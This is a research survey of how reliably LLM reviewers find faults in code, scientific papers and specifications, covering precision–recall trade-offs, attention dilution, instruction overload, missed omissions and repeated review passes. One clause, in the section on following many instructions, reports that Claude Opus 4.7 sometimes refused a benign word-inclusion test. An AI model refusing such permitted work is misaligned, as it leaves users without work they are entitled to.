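The reviewer reported about the same number of findings whether a pull request had five problems or none. This alone explains much of the fall in recall, because a reviewer that reports one or two problems can't find five. PR-Review's prompt may be partly responsible. Because the reviewer also reports problems in clean pull requests, precision depends heavily on how many of the pull requests are clean. About a third of the findings were right on pull requests with known problems. That fell to 16.7% when half the set was clean, and it would be about 3% if nine in ten were clean.

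Zeng and colleagues read 100 of the false alarms about what the code does. In 48 of them, the model had ignored surrounding code that made the change safe. For example, it flagged the unpacking of a variable as a possible crash, although the same commit had created that variable as a tuple, which unpacks safely. In another 17, the model treated any large change as a risk, 16 were too vague to act on, and 13 were objections to a convention of the project.

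Zeng and colleagues let two models from 2025 explore the whole codebase instead of showing them only the changes, and the models did only slightly better. F1 rose from 11.7% to 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 11.7% to 12.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This suggests that missing context may not be the main cause.

That study includes no model newer than GPT-5, but similar tests suggest that open-ended search is still hard for newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29.7% of the human-raised problems in Kumar's pull requests. Results are much better when the reviewer knows what to look for. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives results for WebTestBench, in which models use a checklist to look for defects in web applications. GPT-6 Astra found 74.6% of the defects with 55.1% precision. The checklist probably accounts for some of the difference, because it turns one open-ended search into a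 series of narrower questions, but the material differs too.

### Errors in scientific papers

Reviewing a scientific paper is like reviewing a long specification because much of the argument is in prose and a fault may be a mismatch between distant passages. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collects 83 papers with 91 errors that were serious enough to cause a correction or retraction and that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The papers average about 13,000 tokens and 17.5 images. Each model received the full paper and an instruction to list every error and its location.

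The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the listed errors, and 6.1% of its findings were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next, with 10.1% and 3.1%. A finding counted as correct only if it named the right place and GPT-4.1 judged that it described the same error as the list. All other findings counted as false alarms. Nearly all the papers have a single listed error, so a reviewer that reported five errors in such a paper could score at most 20% precision. Son and colleagues accept this scoring because the experts who read some of the output found it highly unlikely that the models were catching real errors missing from the list.

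The overall score also hides a large difference between kinds of error. Over four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. This matters when comparing o3 with newer models, because Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 equation and proof errors from the same collection. In one pass, Gemini found 16 of them, or 55.2%. Google's tool found 26, or 89.7%. It divides the paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones and merges the reports.

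Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's 21.1%, but o3 was tested on every kind of error, including errors in figures that it couldn't handle. Their grader was also more lenient, since it accepted any logically equivalent description of the error. They acknowledge that the numbers aren't directly comparable. Newer models have probably improved at finding mathematical errors, but by less than the jump from 21% to 55% suggests.

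Precision on these papers isn't reported. The closest evidence is a survey of authors who tried the tool, then running on an older model, before submitting to two computer science conferences. Over 90% of respondents called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other considered it mostly or entirely factual.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested newer models on a wider range of errors by planting 100 in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first batch, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. GPT-5.5 then found 71 and Claude Opus 4.8 found 52. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that all measures had been reported, and no system flagged the omission. A requirement missing from a specification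 poses the same difficulty, because there is no faulty sentence to find.

GPT-5.5 reported 512 findings in total and caught 71 planted errors. Nobody checked whether the other findings were correct, but some may well be, since the original papers had their own flaws.

### Reviewers in daily use

OpenAI trained an early AI reviewer called CriticGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that CriticGPT caught more bugs in model-written code than unaided people did, but also reported some that didn't exist. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes a setting that adjusts the balance between missed bugs and invented ones.

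AI reviewers now in daily use have much larger workloads, but their published results usually cover only one side of the trade-off between finding real faults and raising false alarms. Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, was tested on an unusually well-defined set of bugs. Its developers took the latest 1,000 kernel changes with a "Fixes" tag, which marks a repair and names the earlier change that introduced the bug, and did not filter out difficult cases. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of those bugs. According to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, one instance now reviews every submission to the kernel's main mailing list, with Google paying for the computation.

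The project made this measurement itself, and I know of no outside check on it. It leaves out bugs that nobody has repaired yet, and because the repairs are public, some may have been in the model's training data. It measures recall, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the review produced.

The developers add that Sashiko is "in some sense" already better than people, since human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs. But a sample made up only of bugs that people missed can't show which is better, because people would score zero on it however good they were. The result does show that Sashiko can catch many bugs that human reviewers miss, so it could be useful as a second reviewer.

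OpenAI's evidence about its current reviewer measures how developers respond to its comments, not what share of bugs it finds. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, present the reviewer as a way to check more code than people can read. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of their account, reports that OpenAI's developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. In a talk with the same title as the OpenAI article, Trębacz (2025) said that the model reviews all of the company's internal pull requests and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive.

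These are OpenAI's figures about its own product, and neither measures the share of bugs found. Whether a developer changes the code also doesn't show whether a comment was right, since developers may follow bad advice or ignore a real fault. The company favoured precision over recall so that developers would keep trusting the reviewer. Trębacz also said that the reviewer did much better with access to the whole codebase than with the changes alone. Zeng and colleagues measured a weaker effect with older models.

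### What a real fault costs in reviewer hours

Whether to favour precision or recall depends on how long people take to check findings and how serious a missed fault would be. Suppose a set of web applications contains 100 defects and an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each finding. The precision and recall below come from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* and are averages over many tasks, so counts calculated from them are approximate.

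| | Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 67.3% | 55.1% |
| Recall | 48.2% | 74.6% |
| Real defects found | 48 | 75 |
| Findings to check | 48.2 / 0.673 ≈ 72 | 74.6 / 0.551 ≈ 135 |
| Hours of checking | 17.9 | 33.8 |
| Minutes per real defect | 22 | 27 |

Kimi K3 takes less time per defect found, but it misses 52 defects, about twice as many as Astra. Finding the extra 26 with Astra takes 16 more hours, or 36 minutes per defect. Astra is therefore the better choice if a missed defect would take the team more than 36 minutes to deal with later, as most defects that reach users probably would.

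The checking time per real fault is the time per finding divided by precision. If each finding takes 15 minutes to check, that would be an hour and 42 minutes at GPT-5's 14.7% precision on pull requests, and about four hours at o3's 6.1% on scientific papers. Both benchmarks may count some real but unlisted faults as false alarms, so these times may be too high. Jayaram and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model reports ten issues per pass and has a one in ten chance of finding a critical error each time. Someone must then check about 100 issues to find one such error, which would take 25 hours at the same rate.

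As with verdicts, each real fault takes even longer to find when faults are rarer than in a benchmark. For citation checking, *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of citations were faulty, only about 16% of the warnings from its best independent checker would be right.

Catching the last few errors can take many more findings per error than the average. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made about seven findings per planted error caught and Claude Opus 4.8 about four. But GPT-5.5 caught 19 more errors than Opus and made 285 more findings, or 15 for each additional error. The model fees hardly matter compared with the work of checking these findings, at roughly four cents per error caught for GPT-5.5 and eight for Opus.

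Upgrading to a newer model can unintentionally change the balance between precision and coverage, so a team could find fewer faults than before. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals with points raised by human experts. GPT-5.4 was more precise than GPT-5.2 (93.8% against 88.9%) but covered fewer of the experts' points (26.6% against 32.3%). Coverage also fell from 37.7% with Gemini 3.0 Pro to 13.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

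## Why do LLM reviewers miss faults that a simple script would catch?

GPT-5.6 Terra never flagged the duplicated rows in Dong's data tables, although one line of code would find every duplicate. Calboreanu's production audit took eight rounds to find the mismatch between `priority_score` and `fix_priority`. A program could easily find both faults, and neither requires knowledge that the models lack.

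Some of these misses fit a pattern called attention saturation, in which a reviewer detects a smaller share of faults when it has more text to read or more things to check. Anyone can measure this by planting the same fault in a short file and a long one. The name also suggests a cause, because "attention" is the mechanism by which a language model weighs each word against the others, but there is much less evidence for that cause than for the pattern itself. Models also miss things in inputs so short that a shortage of attention is very unlikely to be the reason.

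### A scanner against a model

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) reports what looks like a direct measurement of the gap between scripts and models. AIRA is a scanner for code that hides its own failures, such as a function that catches an error and still returns "ok". Thirteen of its 15 checks run automatically. In one directory of 28 files, the scanner reported 222 findings, while a language model prompted to audit the same code against the same checks reported five.

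The ratio of 44 to 1 is misleading. Parris used a single model, MiniMax M2, and calls the comparison exploratory. Some of the larger prompts exceeded the model's input limit and lost part of their text, which probably explains why it reported nothing on a repository of 1,124 files. The two counts also measure different things. In one file the scanner made 34 findings and the model six, but the scanner's 34 came from only seven failed checks. The model also marked five of those seven as failed, so it did fairly well on that file when counted by check.

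It did much worse on two others. Across the three files that Parris submitted whole and one at a time, the scanner marked 22 checks as failed, and the model marked 17 of those as passed. The model didn't necessarily miss 17 faults, because the scanner flags whatever matches its rules, and Parris accepts that some of the flagged code is intentional. For example, a program may be designed to catch an error and carry on. Parris doesn't report which of the 17 disputed checks concerned real faults, so the model may have overlooked the flagged problems, correctly judged them harmless, or done some of each.

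A fairer test uses rules that a program can check without error. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes one by Harada and colleagues, who had models write texts under up to ten simple rules, such as a minimum word count. With ten rules, a program found that 21.3% of the answers obeyed them all, while a model acting as judge put the figure at 65.7%. Out of every 100 answers, the judge must therefore have passed at least 44 that broke a rule, which is more than half of the faulty ones. The study dates from 2025, and newer judges may do better.

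### Attention dilution, step by step

A language model contains many attention heads, small components that work in parallel. As the model processes a token, each head gives every earlier token a score for relevance. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%, using a function called softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The head outputs a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Because the weights have a fixed total, each token added to the text lowers the weights of the others slightly.

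Suppose a reviewer has reached `fix_priority` in the second file, and a single earlier token would reveal the mismatch. That token scores 5 and the other $n-1$ tokens all score 0. Since $e^0$ is 1, each irrelevant token adds 1 to the denominator, while the relevant one adds $e^5$, about 148. Its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

| Tokens in the text | Weight if the relevant token scores 5 | Weight if it scores 10 |
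|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 18% |

The relevant token's score is the same in every row of a column, so its weight shrinks only because there are more irrelevant tokens. In the middle column at 10,000 tokens, each irrelevant token has a weight of about 0.01%, but together they have 98.5% of the weight. To keep the relevant token's weight constant, its score lead over the irrelevant tokens would have to grow by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) for every tenfold increase in length.

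This toy case overstates the problem for real models. The lead of 5 is arbitrary, and doubling it nearly removes the difficulty at 1,000 tokens and greatly reduces it at 10,000 (right-hand column). Real models also have many heads in each of many layers, and a single head that picks out the right token can pass the information on to later layers. A field name usually appears more than once, which gives the heads several chances to find it. Even at a weight of 1.5%, the information may still be usable, because the contributions of thousands of unrelated tokens may partly cancel out. Finally, a model that reasons before it answers can copy the two names next to each other and compare them there, if it finds both.

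Dilution is real, though, and in the long run unavoidable. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if all the scores in a head lie within a fixed range of width $\delta$, no token's weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

at the usual softmax setting. This limit falls towards zero as the text grows. They also proved that scores in an ordinary model do stay within such a range, because its vocabulary is finite. In a small demonstration, they trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It put nearly all its weight on the right item in sets of that size, but the weight spread out over the other items as the sets grew.

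How soon this matters depends on the spread $\delta$, so Veličković and colleagues measured it in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the smaller model, it averaged 5.69 and reached 14.78. A head with the average spread could put at most about 7% of its weight on one token of that file, while the head with the widest spread could still put about 72% on one token out of a million. Both figures are best cases, because they assume every other token has the lowest possible score. They show why we can't use a proof about sufficiently long texts to predict whether a given reviewer will miss a given line. The same paper proposes a partial remedy called adaptive temperature, which increases the differences between scores when a head's weights become too even.

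*SSA* (2025) criticizes softmax for nearly the opposite reason, which it calls "saturation": one token with a very high score takes practically all the weight, whether or not it is relevant. Both problems can follow from the same formula. When the highest score's lead over the others is small compared with the logarithm of the text's length, the weight spreads thin, and when the lead is large, one token takes practically all of it. Either could cause a reviewer to miss a fault, so a missed fault doesn't show which of the two happened, or whether attention weights had anything to do with it.

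### Longer inputs

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on tasks that stayed the same while the input grew. In the main experiment, the models had to answer a question using one sentence hidden in a collection of essays or scientific papers. Accuracy fell as the researchers added irrelevant text, and it fell faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence.

Chroma also tested distractors, sentences that nearly matched the one the model had to find. If the question was about writing advice from a college classmate, for example, a distractor might be about advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with a larger effect in longer inputs. Specifications are full of distractors. A document with fields named `priority_score`, `fix_priority` and `priority_level` gives a reviewer many lines that nearly match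 the one it needs. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference in this test, although earlier work that Kutomanov surveys found that models often overlook material in the middle of a long input.

All of these models are at least a year old, and Chroma has a commercial interest in the finding because it works on retrieving relevant passages for models. The results show that length alone can lower accuracy, but not how large the effect is for reviewers in use today. The task was also easier than a review in one respect, because the question specified what to look for.

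### Two hundred and fifty comparisons

Longer documents usually contain more things to check. Suppose a specification refers to fields in 250 places, and each reference must match a definition elsewhere. A script makes all 250 comparisons. If an LLM reviewer also makes all of them, gets each one right with probability $p$, and makes errors independently, its chance of getting them all right is $p^{250}$.

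| Reliability of each comparison | Chance that all 250 are right | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 78% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 8% | 2.5 |

Errors probably come in clusters, because a reviewer that misreads one definition may misjudge every reference to it. Clustering makes a perfect run more likely than the table shows, since the table's figures are based on independent errors. At the extreme, if all the comparisons succeeded or failed together, a reviewer with 99% reliability would have a perfect run 99% of the time. The average number of errors per run is 2.5 either way, so when fewer runs contain errors, each of those runs contains more of them.

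The 8% is the chance of getting all 250 comparisons right, not the chance of catching a particular fault. If only one reference is wrong and a reviewer makes every comparison with 99% reliability, it will catch that fault 99 times in 100, and most of its errors will be false alarms about the other 249. Compounding therefore can't explain why a reviewer would repeatedly miss the same obvious mismatch. That reviewer must be much less reliable than 99% on that comparison, or it isn't making the comparison at all.

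The second possibility fits what reviewers produce. In Zeng and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reviews averaged fewer than two findings, however many problems there were, which doesn't look like the output of an exhaustive check. A model would need thousands of tokens to work through 250 references in writing, and a request to "review this specification" doesn't include an instruction to do that.

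### More instructions at once

Experiments on following instructions give some idea of how models cope with many requirements at once. Older results are consistent with estimating how often a model meets every requirement by multiplying its success rates on each one. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o was tested on 15 simple rules, one at a time. It followed them at rates from 62% to 100%, with an average of about 90%. Multiplying those rates predicts that only about a fifth of its answers would satisfy all 15 rules.

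Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested many more instructions in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* Their benchmark, IFScale, had 20 models write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. Given all 500, the best model included 68% of them, and models tended to favour words near the start of the list. People still cite IFScale for the claim that models can't handle more than a couple of hundred instructions.

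That claim is out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test with newer models, which included all 500 words. Arize then raised the number until they failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. When Claude Opus 4.7 didn't refuse the task, it included about half of 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000, though it did worse at 4,000. Arize sells software for monitoring AI agents and based the GPT-5.5 results on only 92 calls, but it reproduced the original curves for three older models, which makes the improvement credible.

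But including a word is an unusually simple instruction. A model can satisfy 500 such instructions one at a time, without any interfering with the others. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) used more varied instructions and found that compliance fell steeply at much smaller numbers. The table shows the average share of instructions each model followed.

| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
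|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 82.7% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4% | 84.5% | 25.9% | 20.0% |

Part of this decline comes from conflicts between instructions. The study tested 231 pairs of instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model followed both instructions in some pairs less often than would be expected if the instructions were independent, especially when one demanded JSON output. It followed both in other pairs more often than expected. The number of instructions a model can handle therefore depends on which instructions they are.

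Success rates also depend on how answers are scored. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules and counted an answer as a success only if it broke none of them. According to Kutomanov, the success rate was practically zero for all five by 80 rules, however the researchers formatted the list. Even a model that followed each of 80 rules independently 95% of the time would produce a flawless answer less than 2% of the time.

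Kutomanov's own experiment comes closest to a mechanical check. It gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of words to replace, so each step was a simple lookup that a program could score. The model could apply about 37 replacement rules before its accuracy fell below 95%, but only about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. Current models would presumably do far better than GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Like the other tests in this group, this one measures how well a model follows rules when it writes, so the scores may not carry over to the related task of applying a long checklist to somebody else's work.

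### Faults that nobody asked about

A reviewer can also miss a fault because nothing prompted it to consider the circumstances in which the fault appears. *The Bug That Shipped*, a post on the Vagabond Research blog, reports the blog's own experiment on this. Five models wrote code for ten common tasks, each with a well-known way of failing in production, and then reviewed their own code. Over 3,000 trials, they raised the critical failure in 13% of open-ended reviews. When the blog's author asked directly about the circumstances that cause the failure, they explained it every time.

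One task was to write a function that repeats a failed request after a pause of one second, then two, then four. If a server goes down, thousands of clients may wait the same intervals and retry at the same moments, which can bring the server down again. The standard fix is to randomize the pauses. In open-ended reviews, the models noticed the problem between 4% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the function at once, all of them described the failure and recommended the fix.

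The models did worst on faults that aren't visible in any single line of code. For example, a task scheduler they wrote would run every job twice if a company ran two copies of it, so customers might pay twice. Four of the five models never mentioned this fault in a review, and the fifth mentioned it in 8% of its reviews. A script that reads only the code would also miss it, since the code is correct for a single copy.

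In another example, the models wrote a function that exports a database table with `fetchall`, a command that loads every row into memory at once. One review praised the function for handling the rows one at a time. A text search for `fetchall` would have been enough to contradict that claim.

These results show that the models had the necessary knowledge and didn't use it. They don't show that direct questions are a good way to find faults, because asking about 1,000 simultaneous clients reveals most of the answer, and anyone who knew to ask that would already be close to finding the fault. A perfect score on faulty code also doesn't show whether the same question would lead the models to reject sound code. The sentence that Dong added to direct the reviewer's search increased false rejections as well as catches.

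Questions about known risks are still useful because a team can keep a list of them and reuse it. If the list gets long, the team must either put all the questions in one prompt, with the problems that *Instruction Stacking Collapse* describes, or pay for several prompts.

### Faults that leave nothing to read

Models have difficulty detecting missing material even in short texts. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The inputs averaged only about 5,000 tokens, and the standard program `diff` solves this kind of problem perfectly.

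The best model on AbsenceBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, averaged an F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on sequences of numbers and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on pull requests. No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests, the material closest to code review. The project's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists only the original 14 models, so current models have no score on this test.

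Input length explains little of why models struggle with code. For three models that Fu and colleagues examined more closely, it accounted for 55% of the variation in scores on poems, but only 8% on pull requests. The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, and in a review usually only a few are.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because of how attention works. An attention head finds relevant tokens by comparing a query from the current token with a "key" for each earlier token. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy, so it has no key there to find. When they put a visible marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This result fits their explanation, but it would also fit others, because the marker turns a careful comparison into a search for an obvious string. Their comparison with inserted lines has a similar weakness.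 Three of the models found inserted lines in pull requests with an F1 of at least 86%, but those lines came from *Harry Potter* and would have stood out in any code.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, avoided that weakness by using more natural errors. They took notes of medical consultations, which AI systems now often draft, and either removed an established fact or added or altered one. A model then read the consultation's transcript and the note, and looked for problems in the note. The researchers tested eight versions of this judge and counted how often each gave a flawed note a lower score than the intact version, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Depending on the version, the judge did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing.

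Telling the judge to look for missing information didn't solve the problem. Two versions with that instruction and a yes-or-no answer flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete notes, so they were stricter but not much better at telling the two apart. Fox and colleagues also tried voting and automatic prompt rewriting, with similar results. A second family of models showed the same difference between added and missing facts, although one version of that judge detected about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms.

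The models caught more omissions when, instead of searching for a gap, they listed the facts in the transcript and checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. In the main tests, the judges ran without reasoning to match the cost of routine use, so the results may understate what a model can do with more time.

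*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports even higher miss rates for small models. Its judges, which had up to 26 billion parameters, passed between 78% and 99% of worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required step. The paper notes that passing such a solution isn't always an error, because the question was whether the answer followed, and a reader can sometimes work out the missing step. Specifications pose the same difficulty, since a requirement may be missing by mistake or left out because everyone involved takes it for granted.

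Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating the cause in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". When the models judged one word at a time, F1 was 0.60 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 0.77 for the largest. When they had to list all the matching words at once, the scores were 0.26 and 0.48. The list was far too short for dilution to explain the difference, and the rule was in the prompt, so missing information doesn't explain it either.

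Models have the same weakness when they review somebody else's list. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, models flagged wrong entries 30 percentage points more often than they raised false alarms on clean lists. For missing entries the difference was only 9 points, and the 95% interval includes zero. A reviewer can question each entry it sees, but to notice a missing one it has to produce the full list itself.

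Reasoning before answering can close the gap between how well a model judges single words and how well it lists them. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1's advantage at judging fell from 0.26 to 0.01. This worked because the rule was short and exact. When the models had to write tests from a prose description, reasoning helped Claude Opus somewhat but did not help GPT-5.1.

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to write a program to apply the word rule instead of applying it themselves. The programs reached an F1 of about 0.99 on the same lists, higher than the models' own word-by-word judgements. So a model that can't reliably do a mechanical check by reading may still be able to write a script that does it reliably.

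## What does running the review again add?

When the same LLM reviewer reads unchanged work a second time, it usually finds a few real faults it missed before, repeats many it already reported, and raises new false alarms. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends largely on how the team combines the two lists of findings.

Song (2026) measured what repeated review adds in *More Rounds, More Noise*, using ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30, and each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.6, working in a new session that contained only the artefact and not the conversation that had produced it. Song calls this Cross-Context Review.

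Song compared one such review with three setups that added a second round. In the first setup, the second reviewer saw only the artefact. In the second, it also saw some follow-up questions from the first round. In the third, it saw the artefact, those questions, and answers from a session standing in for the author. Two-round scores cover the findings of both rounds together, and the counts are averages per artefact.

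| | Findings | Planted errors found | False findings | Duplicates | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 9.3 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.529 | 0.376 |
| Second pass sees only the artefact | 18.4 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.620 | 0.263 |
| Second pass also sees questions | 15.4 | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.591 | 0.293 |
| Second pass also sees questions and answers | 15.2 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.607 | 0.303 |

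Every kind of second round raised recall and lowered F1, and Song concludes that the best number of rounds is exactly one.

Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because Song counts duplicates, findings that restate a fault already reported, against precision. A second reviewer who independently confirms a real error therefore lowers the score. Without duplicates, the averages in the table give a precision of 2.64/(2.64 + 5.23), or 34%, for one pass and 3.10/(3.10 + 9.70), or 24%, for two fresh passes. F1 is then roughly 0.41 for one pass and 0.35 for two, which shrinks the gap by nearly half.

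Some of the "false" findings may also be real. Reviewers got credit only for reporting the five planted errors, so if Claude made another mistake while writing an artefact, a reviewer's report of it counted as false. A manual check of 20 borderline cases found no such mistakes, but Song counted hundreds of findings as false.

The fresh second pass also ran only once per artefact, while the other conditions ran three times, and single runs can differ a lot. In the earlier *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) ran the one-pass review three times on the same artefacts, with a different scoring program, and got F1 scores of 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%. That paper originally reported that a review in a new session beats a review in the session that wrote the artefact. Song has since withdrawn the claim, partly because one run's records might not be unedited model output. The corrected F1 scores are 28.6%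 for the new session and 27.1% for the writing session, too close to separate. A second review within the writing session scored 21.7%, still clearly worse than a single review in a new session.

### Pressure to find something

Song attributes the extra false findings to "false positive pressure". On this account, the first round finds the easy errors, and the second reviewer, still expected to report something, adds guesses. In one code artefact, the reviewer found three real errors in the first round and made seven new findings in the second, only one of them real. The others included speculation about performance, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases.

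The counts fit a simpler explanation, that the fresh second reviewer just did the same thing again. It had no information from the first round, so pressure to find something new could not have affected it. Two passes produced 18.4 findings, almost exactly twice the 9.3 from one pass. The second pass added 4.47 false findings, slightly fewer than the first, but only 0.43 new real errors, because the first pass had already found most of the real errors on its list. The ratio of false findings to new real errors therefore rose from about two to one in the first pass to about ten to one in the second, even though the reviewer was no less accurate.

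The reviewers who saw material from the first round added 3.94 false findings with the questions and 3.24 with the questions and answers, fewer than the reviewer who saw none of it. If pressure were the main cause, they should have added more. Pressure may still play some part, but the result can be explained without it.

The evidence is more direct for a second problem, which Song calls "Review Target Drift". In a pilot, Song asked the second reviewer to check the author's answers as well as the artefact. In one case, three of its four new findings criticised the answers, for example for a type mismatch in a fix that the author had suggested. Such criticisms may be correct, but they don't identify faults in the artefact. Song then told the reviewer to use the answers just for reference, but false findings in the pilot fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per artefact. Song suggests giving the next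 reviewer a structured summary of earlier findings instead of the conversation, but didn't test this.

### Keep everything, or keep what recurs

The fresh second pass, which had the lowest score in the table, amounts to joining the lists from two independent reviews. Song also ran three independent reviews and kept only the findings that appeared in at least two. This gave an F1 of 0.393, the highest in the study and slightly above the 0.376 for a single review. "One round is best" is therefore a fair conclusion about joining lists without filtering them, and Song advises teams with computation to spare to run independent reviews in parallel.

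Zeng and colleagues found a larger benefit on real pull requests. They ran the same review tool several times on each change and had a model merge the reports into one. F1 rose markedly, even when a single model wrote and merged all the reports. Merging had a lot of room to help because one model reported only 27 of the known problems in all five of its runs.

A vote also discards any real fault that only one run noticed. Dong instead counted a function as rejected if any of GPT-5.6 Terra's eight readings rejected it. Recall rose by 1.63 to 1.68 points for each extra point of false rejections, however many readings Dong combined. If one function in ten were faulty, the seven extra readings would catch about 19 more faulty functions per 1,000 and reject about 100 more correct ones. A team could reasonably accept that trade-off for payment software but not for an internal dashboard.

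Repeating a review also adds little without some randomness, because nearly identical readings find nearly the same problems. Dong's system ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0, a setting where a model nearly always picks its most likely next token. Eight readings raised its recall by only 3.0 points, though the model itself may be part of the reason the gain was so small.

### Merging duplicates and confirming the rest

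Combined lists of findings take a long time to check. At 15 minutes per finding, checking Song's first pass would take about 53 minutes for each real error. The fresh second pass added, on average, about 9 findings and 0.43 new errors, so finding each new error would take more than five hours of checking. Removing the duplicates first would cut that to just under three hours.

Duplicate findings can be hard to recognise. In the small specification from the start of this report, one run might report that `repair.md` reads a field that nothing writes, and another that `triage.md` writes a field that nothing reads. These are the same fault, but a program that matches findings by file and line would keep both. Matching by type of fault would merge them, but would also merge two different mismatches that each need a repair.

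According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, the security company Theori had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 28 applications, then scanned them with its own testing platform. The scans returned 8,827 detections. Theori merged the duplicates and tried to build a working attack for each remaining problem, which left 434 confirmed vulnerabilities, about 5% of the detections. Reading the raw list at 15 minutes per detection would have taken about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

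The published account doesn't separate duplicates from detections that Theori couldn't confirm, and some of the unconfirmed ones may be real faults that are hard to exploit, so the share of false detections may be lower than 95%. But a working attack is much stronger evidence than another model's agreement, because anyone can run it and see what happens.

### Stable verdicts, unstable lists

Pass-or-fail verdicts can look far more repeatable than searches. Mahmud asked three reviewers for five verdicts each on 228 hardware modules, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Each reviewer gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules.

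| Reviewer | All five right | All five wrong | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 213 | 2 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 205 | 9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 184 | 28 | 16 |

Voting didn't help because GPT-5.4 usually repeated its mistakes. Its majority verdict was wrong on 38 modules, and on 28 of those all five answers were wrong in the same way. A team that treated five matching answers from GPT-5.4 as proof would be wrong about 13% of the time.

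Searches vary much more from run to run. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran a vulnerability scanner ten times on identical input, with a language model judging the candidates. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but not the same ones. The ten runs together flagged 243 places in the code, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, a second run added 32 findings and a third added 18 more.

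*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a similar result outside software. Single runs caught 36% to 41% of 59 confirmed false statements in medical answers, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. More than half of the statements caught by the three runs were caught by only one of them. The true recall may be lower because the human audit covered only questions that at least one run had flagged.

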